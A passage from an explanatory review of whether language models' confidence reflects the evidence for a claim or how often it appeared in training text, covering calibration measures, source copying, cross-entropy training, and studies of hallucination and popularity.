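# Whether a language model's confidence tracks the evidence for a claim or its familiarity

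## What confidence, support and familiarity mean and how to tell them apart

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask chat assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, factual questions like who directed a film, which two drugs interact, or when a treaty came into force. The confidence of an answer may show in its wording, in a percentage if the user asks for one, or in probabilities inside the program. That confidence may come from good sources that support the answer, or from how often the answer and the names in it appeared in the text the model learned from. Well-supported claims also tend to appear often, so a reader usually cannot tell which of these made an answer confident.

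The difference matters because readers act on confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that people tend to follow a wrong answer that sounds sure and double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. Their examples include court decisions that models invented and presented with complete assurance. If confidence follows repetition, models will sound surest about the errors that people repeat most, and a reader who has heard the same error elsewhere has little reason to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no measurement of how well confidence matches correctness.

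### Where the probabilities come from

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To train a model, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) gives the size of the OLMo models' training text as about 7.4 trillion tokens, or 27 terabytes. OLMo's developers publish all of their training text, but most developers keep theirs private. To answer a question, the finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

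### Three ways to read confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the answer probability, the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. It would shrink further with every token added, so long answers would look doubtful just because they are long. Researchers therefore average the token probabilities. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain mean, which is 0.73 in this example. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, which is 0.71.

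The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability.

Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase in which the model says how sure it is. Some experimenters ask for a percentage, and others offer a scale of phrases. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for example, uses a scale from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). A model produces these statements by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, so a stated 90% need not match the answer probability. Stated confidence also shifts with the phrasing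 of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate their own fixed answers again under equivalent wordings, and the ratings for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

Sample agreement, or output consistency, is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. The assumption is that a model with a firm basis for its answer will repeat it, while a model that is guessing will vary its answers. But a model will also repeat a mistake it has learned firmly. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers repeated the original mistake. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. The samples all come from one model with one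 training history, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of the answer.

### Calibration and ranking

To judge any of these readings one needs, for each answer, a confidence score and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Calibration is agreement between the two over many answers: of the answers given at 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, often ten, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

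$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers. An ECE of zero means confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, although its confidence can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A second measure, AUROC, tests whether confidence separates the two. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model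 that always reports 0.7 scores 0.5 because all its answers tie.

We can't tell from good scores on both measures where a model's confidence comes from. Suppose a model's confidence depends only on how often its answer appeared in training. It reports 90% when the answer appeared on many pages and 50% when it appeared on few. It answers 200 questions, with the following results.

| Answer in the training text | Support from sources | Answers | Correct | Confidence |
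|---|---|---|---|---|
| On many pages | Good | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| On many pages | Poor | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| On few pages | Good | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| On few pages | Poor | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Of the 100 answers at 90% confidence, 90 are right, and of the 100 at 50%, half are, so the ECE is exactly zero. The AUROC is a respectable 0.74. Yet the model does not use support to set its confidence, and in the two middle rows it gives ten repeated falsehoods 90% and fifty documented truths only 50%. When the same model is tested on only those sixty questions, the AUROC falls to 0, because every wrong answer now outranks every right one, and the ECE rises to 0.57. An average over ordinary questions cannot show what the confidence depends on, because frequency and support agree for most of them.

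### Support and familiarity

Evidential support is how strongly the available sources favour a claim, when each is weighted by its reliability and its independence from the others. Because support depends on the available sources, a claim can have strong support and still turn out false, as happens when new evidence overturns a careful consensus. In the Bayesian tradition, which *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) applies to language models, evidence supports a claim if it raises the claim's probability.

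Familiarity is how often a claim, or the names and wording in it, occurred in training or in the prompt, regardless of how well the claim is supported. The exact sentence may have appeared many times, or only the name of the person in it, or only that name alongside the name of a town. None of these counts depends on who wrote the text or where the writer got the information.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly distinguish two questions about trust: when to believe an output and what evidence supports it. Calibration addresses the first question, while the second requires some form of attribution, which here means linking a claim in an answer to a source said to support it. Confidence itself can also be computed from how well identified sources support the claim (attribution-grounded confidence).

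### A worked example

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the outset. Answer A appears on 1,000 web pages, all copied from one original source. Answer B appears on three pages whose authors each investigated independently. The one original source for A and the three for B are each right 80% of the time, and a source that is wrong gives the other answer.

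Bayes' rule compares how probable this pattern of pages would be under each answer. If B is true, A's source was wrong (0.2) and B's three independent sources were all right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), which gives 0.2 × 0.512 = 0.1024. If A is true, A's source was right (0.8) and B's three sources were all wrong (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), which gives 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.0064. The 999 further copies don't affect the calculation, because they would exist whether the original was right or wrong. The pattern is therefore 16 times as probable if B is true, so the probability of B is 16/17, about 94%.

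If confidence matched page frequency, B would get 3/1,003, or 0.3%. Someone who used Bayes' rule but mistook the 1,000 pages for independent reports would be even further off, with odds of $4^{997}$ to 1 for A. A's one source would have to be right 98.5% of the time for A to deserve as much confidence as B.

Real pages are seldom pure copies, and partly dependent reports count for more than copies but less than independent reports. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for a case in which one source issues three agreeing reports, each right 65% of the time. If the reports err independently, they count as three. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 1.70 independent reports. At 0.6 they count as 1.27, and at 1, where they are verbatim copies, they count as one. For numerical estimates with normally distributed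 errors, $k$ reports with correlation $\rho$ count as $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent reports, so a thousand reports with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.3.

Copies can also be evidence. The 999 copies added no support above because we assumed that people would have copied the page just as readily if it were false. But if an editor reprints 90% of true stories and 45% of false ones, each reprint doubles the odds that the story is true. Four such editors, checking separately, would make A as well supported as B. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that non-independent opinions do not always add nothing. The value of a page count therefore depends on how the pages came about, which can't be determined from the count alone.

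### Why the two usually agree

True claims tend to be repeated more often than false ones. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) explains why in the context of databases. A question typically has one true answer and many possible false ones, so independent sources that are right give the same answer, while those that are wrong tend to give different ones. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, the answer with the most independent sources is the most likely to be true as long as each source is wrong less than about 91% of the time. With only one possible wrong answer, as in the example above, that limit drops to 50%.

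This no longer holds when sources copy one another. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third, including its mistakes. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. Discounting the copies corrects two of those errors, and giving more weight to the sources that now look more accurate corrects the last.

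People also rely on repetition. A statement they have met before is easier to process, which makes it seem truer. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that this habit is reasonable if most of the statements a person meets are true. The same condition applies to training text. If most of that text is true, a model that follows familiarity will usually be right, and its confidence will look well founded. But the condition can fail on particular topics. Training text may be reliable on chemistry and full of repeated false claims about celebrities.

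### Cases that separate them

Telling the two apart takes cases in which familiarity and support diverge, and research on language models draws on four.

Popular falsehoods, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, are very familiar but poorly supported. A model's confidence in such a claim would be low if it tracked support and high if it tracked familiarity. These cases don't separate the two perfectly, because people who correct a popular error also repeat it, so the training text contains the claim and its denial in nearly the same words.

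Rare but well-documented facts have strong support but low familiarity. For example, an official register may record a minor basketball player's birthplace, though few pages mention it. If a model reports low confidence in such a fact, it may never have learned it. Stronger evidence that confidence tracks familiarity is a model giving the right answer but reporting less confidence in it than in a popular mistake.

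Copied reports make a claim more familiar but add little or no support for it, and they are common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. This is a lower bound, because the sample left out the counterparts of many copies. Of 150 pairs that they labelled, 82% were real cases of dependence, mostly wire-service stories and articles shared between titles with the same owner. Counting the sources behind a set of pages is hard even for software built to do it. Their detector, which compares wording, caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that a language model had reworded. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that weighing reports properly requires information about their provenance. Ordinary text often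 omits this information.

Experimenters have the most control over evidence when they supply it in the prompt. They write or select the documents, know what the documents support, and can change that support while keeping the question fixed. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts passages into those that support the correct answer, support a wrong one, are merely on the topic, or are unrelated to it. Models also receive evidence this way outside the laboratory, when retrieval software fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Using invented names gives a cleaner test, because it brings familiarity from training close to zero. Metales and colleagues put false claims about invented people to four models, which accepted at most 1% of them when the prompt held no report. Any acceptance beyond that came from the reports. Repetition inside a prompt is also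 a form of familiarity, and Llama 3.2, a small open model, went from accepting 6% of the claims after one report to 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets.

### The limits of popularity as a measure

For claims learned in training, familiarity could be measured directly by counting occurrences in the training text, but for most models nobody outside the company can do this. Researchers instead use popularity, a measurable stand-in for how often an entity (a person, place, film or other named thing) occurs. Ni and colleagues measure it by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the entity. For pairs of entities, they use the co-occurrence count, the number of Wikipedia documents in which both appear. They describe both measures as proxies for exposure in training, and their findings on confidence as correlations that do not establish a cause.

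The proxies are less reliable for obscure entities. Mozafari and colleagues compared Wikipedia pageviews with actual counts in the OLMo training text for 2,000 entities and found an average rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was only 0.10 among the rarest entities and 0.41 among the most common. The gap between the overall correlation and those within each group is somewhat exaggerated, because they kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type, which makes the overall ordering easy, and because any correlation weakens within a narrow range. Even so, pageviews can separate famous entities from obscure ones but can hardly rank the obscure ones, which is a serious limitation because rare truths are one of the cases that matter most.

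Other proxies are no better. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares how often entities occur in Wikidata, a public database of facts, with how often they occur in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and reports a correlation of 0.29. The proxies also don't agree closely with one another. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports correlations between 0.26 and 0.41 among links in a fact database, mentions in Wikipedia and pageviews. Two studies that both control for "popularity" may therefore have controlled for rather different things.

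A count of an entity's mentions also doesn't show which name the text used. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts all mentions of an entity and, separately, the mentions under one particular name. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are the same person, but a question that uses the second name draws on far fewer mentions. Popularity also describes a name rather than the claim a model is confident in. Counting how often two names appear together comes closer to the claim than counting either name alone, but it still records only that they appeared together. A film and its producer may share many documents, none of which names the producer as director.

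Popular entities tend to be better documented as well as more often mentioned. If a model's confidence rises with an entity's popularity, the cause could therefore be either stronger evidence or greater familiarity, and researchers need to hold something fixed to tell which. Ni and colleagues hold correctness fixed by looking at wrong answers separately, where good sources are unlikely to be the reason for high confidence.

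## How predicting text turns frequency into probability

Training text has no labels for true and false. At each position, the training software computes a loss called cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Training lowers the average loss.

### Why the best prediction copies the proportions

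Suppose the training text asks 100 times, in the same words, in which city diplomats signed a certain treaty. Seventy passages answer Vienna and thirty answer Geneva. If the model gives Vienna probability $q$ and Geneva the rest, its average loss is

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.7/q+0.3/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=0.7$, where the loss is 0.611. The loss is 0.693 at $q=0.5$ and 0.935 at $q=0.95$, so a model that is nearly certain of the majority answer predicts this text worse than one that gives both answers equal probability.

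The same holds for any number of answers. If answer $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the text and the model gives it probability $q_i$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i+\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The part without $q_i$ depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The other part is never negative and is zero only when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. The same holds for answers of several tokens, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that minimises its loss on tokens also minimises its loss on whole documents.

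Training approaches this point in small steps. The model computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is $q_i-p_i$. If Vienna is the answer in 70% of the text, training raises its score when the model gives it a probability of 60% and lowers its score when the model gives it 80%. At 70%, the slope is zero.

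The formula has no term for how reliable a passage is or whether it is independent of the others. In the earlier example of 1,000 copied pages against three independent ones, the loss is lowest when the model gives the better-supported answer a probability of 0.3%. Developers remove many duplicates before training, as Kalai and Vempala note, which brings the counts closer to the number of distinct texts, although reworded copies can still be counted as distinct.

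### What pulls a model away from the proportions

The derivation assumes that the question always appears with the same surrounding text and that the model can fit each question separately, but neither is true in real training.

The model predicts each token from all the text before it, so the kind of text that precedes an answer affects the answer's probability. Suppose 60 of the 100 treaty passages come from reference works, and 57 of those give Vienna as the answer. The other 40 come from forums, and 13 of those give Vienna. The total is still 70, but the best prediction is 95% for Vienna after text that reads like a reference work and about 33% after text that reads like a forum. A model can therefore be right more often than its training text as a whole if its prompts resemble the more reliable part. This example doesn't show whether the model also learns from explicit warnings that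 a passage is false.

A model uses the same internal numbers to answer every question, so what it learns from one multiplication problem changes its answers to others. If correct answers all follow one rule, each makes the others easier to predict, and this generalisation may give the correct answer to a particular problem more probability than its frequency alone would. Errors without a pattern don't gain probability this way, because the model has to memorise each one separately. But a false rule that people apply consistently should be about as easy to learn as the true one, so generalisation should make correct answers more probable relative to scattered errors, but little or no more probable relative to consistent ones.

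### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics. The main training text contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors are random, so a step that should end in 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. In the other they are coherent, meaning a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c, produces all the errors for a type of problem.

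To measure what the models had learned, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability. The correct solution occurs once in the training text, and the wrong ones together also occur once. A model that matches these frequencies therefore gives the correct solution a 50% share, however many wrong solutions are listed.

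| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Pairs won, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

In a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the correct solution got 59.0% of the probability against random errors. A second set of problems from a different generator gave 59.4% at the same size. The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. Its share fell slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When the solutions were equally long, its share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

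Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares against random errors do not mean that they have a bias toward falsehood. When Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions to a related set of arithmetic problems, the 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct solutions 64.1% of the total, while the 86-million-parameter model gave them 99.7%.

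### Why comparing pairs overstates the preference for truth

Researchers usually test such models by pairing each correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the correct one gets more probability. Even with the smallest model, it does in 71.7% of pairs. But a correct answer can win its pair when wrong answers are just as likely in total, because they can split their probability. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which error goes with which problem. With 12 possible errors, the average for the random version, it gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so the correct solution wins every pair even though errors get half the probability.

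At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability it shared with the one wrong solution in the training text, 27.6 points above an even split. Against the full list it had 59.0%, a lead of only 9 points. The correct solution was more probable in 87.4% of pairs, which is 37.4 points above an even split and exaggerates the 9-point lead about fourfold.

Krestnikov made this mistake in the first version of the work. The correct solution won 47% of pairs when the errors came from one false rule, and 79% when they came from two, with a random choice between them for each problem. Krestnikov took this as evidence that models favour the answers that are easiest to compress, but withdrew the claim because the correct solution's share of the total had barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

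Pair tests measure how answers rank against each other. When the wrong answers vary, the correct answer can be the most probable one even if its probability is no higher than its share of the answers in the training text, just as it can win a vote among independent sources that make different mistakes. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. A model's choice of answer can therefore look much better than the probability it gives that answer would suggest.

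### More errors, and errors with a pattern

When Krestnikov added more random errors per problem, the correct solution lost less probability than its frequency alone would imply. With one, two and four errors for each correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give the correct one 50%, 33.3% and 20%. Models with 86 million parameters gave it 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%.

With coherent errors, the models' preferences followed frequency more closely. When 60% of the solutions in the training text followed the false rule, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Each problem here has only one wrong solution, so the probability of error isn't split among several alternatives and the pair test is fair. The test still measures only how often the models prefer the false solution, not by how much.

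Another experiment varied how easily a model could predict which error would appear. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus an offset. In the learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets was added. In the random version, the offset was random. Krestnikov scored both against the same list of possible errors, about 17 per problem, using models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 43.1% to 44.7% with learnable ones. When the offset depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6% to 49.2%.

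This fits the idea that models are less likely to reject false answers that follow a predictable pattern, but the models may have become less sure of the correct answer without adopting the false one. In the learnable version, they still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer that fit the pattern (65.1% of the two combined, at 474 million parameters). The two versions also used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the arithmetic in each.

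A consistent error does not always beat the correct solution. One false rule added a constant to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The correct solution still beat this error 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% of the time at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the exception.

Experiments on small models like these can show how the loss behaves when right and wrong answers have the same frequency and format and nothing else distinguishes their sources. Large training sets offer many other clues, including the style of a page and its agreement with thousands of related facts. Mathematics is also unusual because the correct answer follows from the question. No rule gives a minor politician's birthplace, so generalisation helps less with facts of that kind. Krestnikov ran one test on Wikipedia, replacing names consistently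 in half of the training paragraphs so that, for example, every "France" became "Japan". The models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. The largest of all these models had about 3 billion parameters and was trained only on simple text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

### Confidence in a meaning

People can phrase the same answer in many ways, but the loss applies to particular tokens, so it isn't obvious that training on tokens should give a model sensible confidence in the meaning of its answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when it does.

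To measure a model's confidence, they draw 50 answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share. If 35 of the answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They call a model semantically calibrated if its confidence, measured this way, matches its accuracy.

The theory starts from an overconfident model. Suppose that on a large set of questions it has 70% confidence in its main answer, and the training text gives that answer only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of the main answer, so that together they hold 60%, and raising the rest to 40% would reduce the average loss by

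$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

per question. The gain is small, but training has no reason to leave it unclaimed. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier work proves weaker versions of this assumption, but not the assumption itself.

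The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. This leads to three predictions. A base model, which is trained only to predict text, should be calibrated when it answers directly. Further training that rewards preferred answers can break calibration, because it no longer minimises cross-entropy. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it beforehand.

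More than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, gave largely consistent results. Nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many of the assistant versions were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version further trained on example answers, still with cross-entropy, stayed better calibrated than one also trained on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. Base models that reasoned step by step through school mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of their answers.

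In a more direct test, small add-ons to five Qwen models learned to predict, from the question alone, how each model's own answers would divide among different meanings. Where the add-on predicted this accurately, the model tended to be well calibrated. Predicting calibration this way doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

### Calibrated to the text or to the truth

In the proof, the "correct" answer is the one paired with the question in the training data. The theory therefore predicts calibration to the truth only as far as the answers in the training text are true. Suppose 80% of the text on some question repeats a popular mistake. A base model that matches the text will assign that mistake a probability of 80%. This is an accurate forecast of what other text on the question will say, but the answer is still false.

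Trivia questions can't show whether a model's confidence tracks evidence or familiarity, because most text that answers them agrees with the answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its correct answers don't follow the distribution of the training text. Poor calibration on TruthfulQA would therefore be consistent with the theory. They also note that the theory strictly covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and that applying it to a trivia set assumes a large and varied body of text covers such questions well enough.

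Their base models were also well calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions selected for difficulty, where low accuracy went with low confidence. This confidence helps a reader judge whether the model has the answer, but not how well documented the fact is. A model can correctly assign low confidence to its answer about a fact that an official register clearly records.

### Facts that appear only once

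Rare facts cause a different kind of error, which would occur even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Their argument begins with a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If one document is removed at random from a million training documents, each stating one such fact, the chance that no other document states its fact is the share of documents whose fact appears only once. If that share is 20%, about 20% of future documents will state facts that the training text does not contain.

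Now suppose the model only ever repeated facts it had seen. It would give them 100% of its probability, although they make up only 80% of future text, and so it would be miscalibrated. To be calibrated it must give about 20% to facts it has not seen. But it can't tell the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods, and there are vastly more falsehoods, since for every lunch a person ate there are countless lunches they did not eat. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements. With certain assumptions about how the facts are distributed, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

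$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ \text{share seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents. With a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms total less than 0.01. So if 20% of the facts in its training data appear only once, a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time when it writes about such matters.

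Calibration again means agreement with the text. Statements that the model produces with a given probability must have that same probability, on average, in natural text. The result does not explain errors about facts that appear several times or that follow from a rule. For example, titles of academic papers usually appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have some other cause, such as limited capacity.

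*Innovation* (2026) separates the result's claim that a calibrated model must make some errors of this sort from its claim that their rate is close to the share of facts the model has not seen. In practice the relationship is looser than the formula might suggest. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the weights on the two main terms varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. It also reduced false statements by deliberately miscalibrating models, concentrating their probability on facts they had learned well. This improves accuracy by tying a model's output more closely to what is familiar.

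### Adding questions and the option not to answer

The 2023 argument concerns a model that writes freely, with no question to answer and no way to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add both. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any model can do this task if one accepts the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, the two error rates obey

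$$\text{writing errors}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{judging errors}-\frac{|\text{valid}|}{|\text{errors}|}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that threshold. If the training text contains nothing about certain birthdays, a model can do little better than chance at judging claims about them. Its judging errors are then close to one half, and its writing errors are close to one.

For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate is again roughly the share seen once, now counted over questions that appear with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound's smaller terms subtract only about one percentage point. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to this minimum, so the argument can't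 establish a much higher one. The bound alone doesn't determine whether a model can recall a rare fact that it did see.

They explain why $\delta$ should be small after training in much the same way as Nakkiran and colleagues explain semantic calibration. If multiplying the probability of all the accepted statements by some factor would lower the loss, training should already have made that change. Training therefore pushes base models towards calibration and, with it, towards these errors. Some systems can avoid them. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make such an error, but it would predict text poorly.

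A model should be much less confident in its errors about rare facts than in the popular falsehoods it repeats. If a model has no information about a person's birthday and its probabilities match its training text, it spreads them over the whole year. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when it was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Low agreement between samples would expose that guess, but not a misconception that thousands of pages repeat. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from the training text as another cause of false answers, but they do not analyze them formally, and their bounds assume that the text contains no errors.

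They also argue that common tests encourage models to keep guessing after further training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. They propose stating a threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its probability $p$ of being right exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. This would reward a model for knowing how likely it is to match the answer key, whether that knowledge comes from evidence for the claim or familiarity with it.

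### What sounds true and what is true

A base model's behaviour on unusual claims can also change during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this using OLMo3's published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training. They tested the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Each prompt begins with claims that are as true or false as they sound, such as "Crocodiles are reptiles" and "The Renaissance began in Japan", each correctly labelled "True" or "False". It ends with a claim that is the opposite of how it sounds. This is either one of 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, or one of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The researchers compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, averaging over four random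 choices of the opening claims.

Accuracy went up and down between checkpoints, as the models sometimes followed what was true and sometimes what sounded true. Two models from Apertus, another open project, did the same. A companion test shows how abrupt such changes can be. OLMo3-32B had to solve subtraction problems after seeing a series of examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens. After 2.19 trillion, it continued the series instead of subtracting and scored 0%. After 2.21 trillion, it scored 81.7%.

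Wen and colleagues checked several mundane explanations. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable over the same period, so the models had not become worse in general. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so they were not just small changes reversing the order of two nearly tied answers. One additional training step hardly changed the results. They propose that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails. They support this with an experiment on the subtraction test, in which they could stabilise the model's behaviour in either direction by choosing the data. They did not repeat that experiment with true and false claims.

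The opening claims in each prompt fit two rules equally well, answering "True" when a claim is true or answering "True" when it sounds true. A low score therefore shows which rule a checkpoint followed, not that the model lacked the facts. The cross-entropy loss only weakly favors one rule over the other, because both lead to the same prediction on most text.

The researchers also sorted the claims by how plausible they sound, which can differ from how often they occur, and did not count them in OLMo3's training text. A surprising truth may be familiar, since lists of curious facts repeat that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The scores could also reflect a bias towards one answer. Every surprising truth has the answer "True" and every misconception has the answer "False", so a checkpoint that simply favoured one word would do well on one set and badly on the other.

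## How the popularity of names shapes answers and confidence

If a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training text, it should answer best about the things that text mentions most. Two studies from 2023 found this pattern. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* reports that Kandpal and colleagues tested models on questions from existing collections and found that they were less likely to answer correctly when the fact was rare in training text. Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, and found that models struggled with entities whose Wikipedia pages had few views. Researchers call these rarely mentioned entities and facts the long tail.

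### Counting facts in open training text

Since then, researchers have used models with public training text to count how often facts appear in that text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, it counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

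That correlation describes groups of facts and overstates how well a count predicts any single one. Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from the rest. In English, a cut-off of 108 documents classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate. In Catalan, the best cut-off classified only 63% correctly, and the model recalled 384 facts that fell below it. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to the model having learned the fact from English text.

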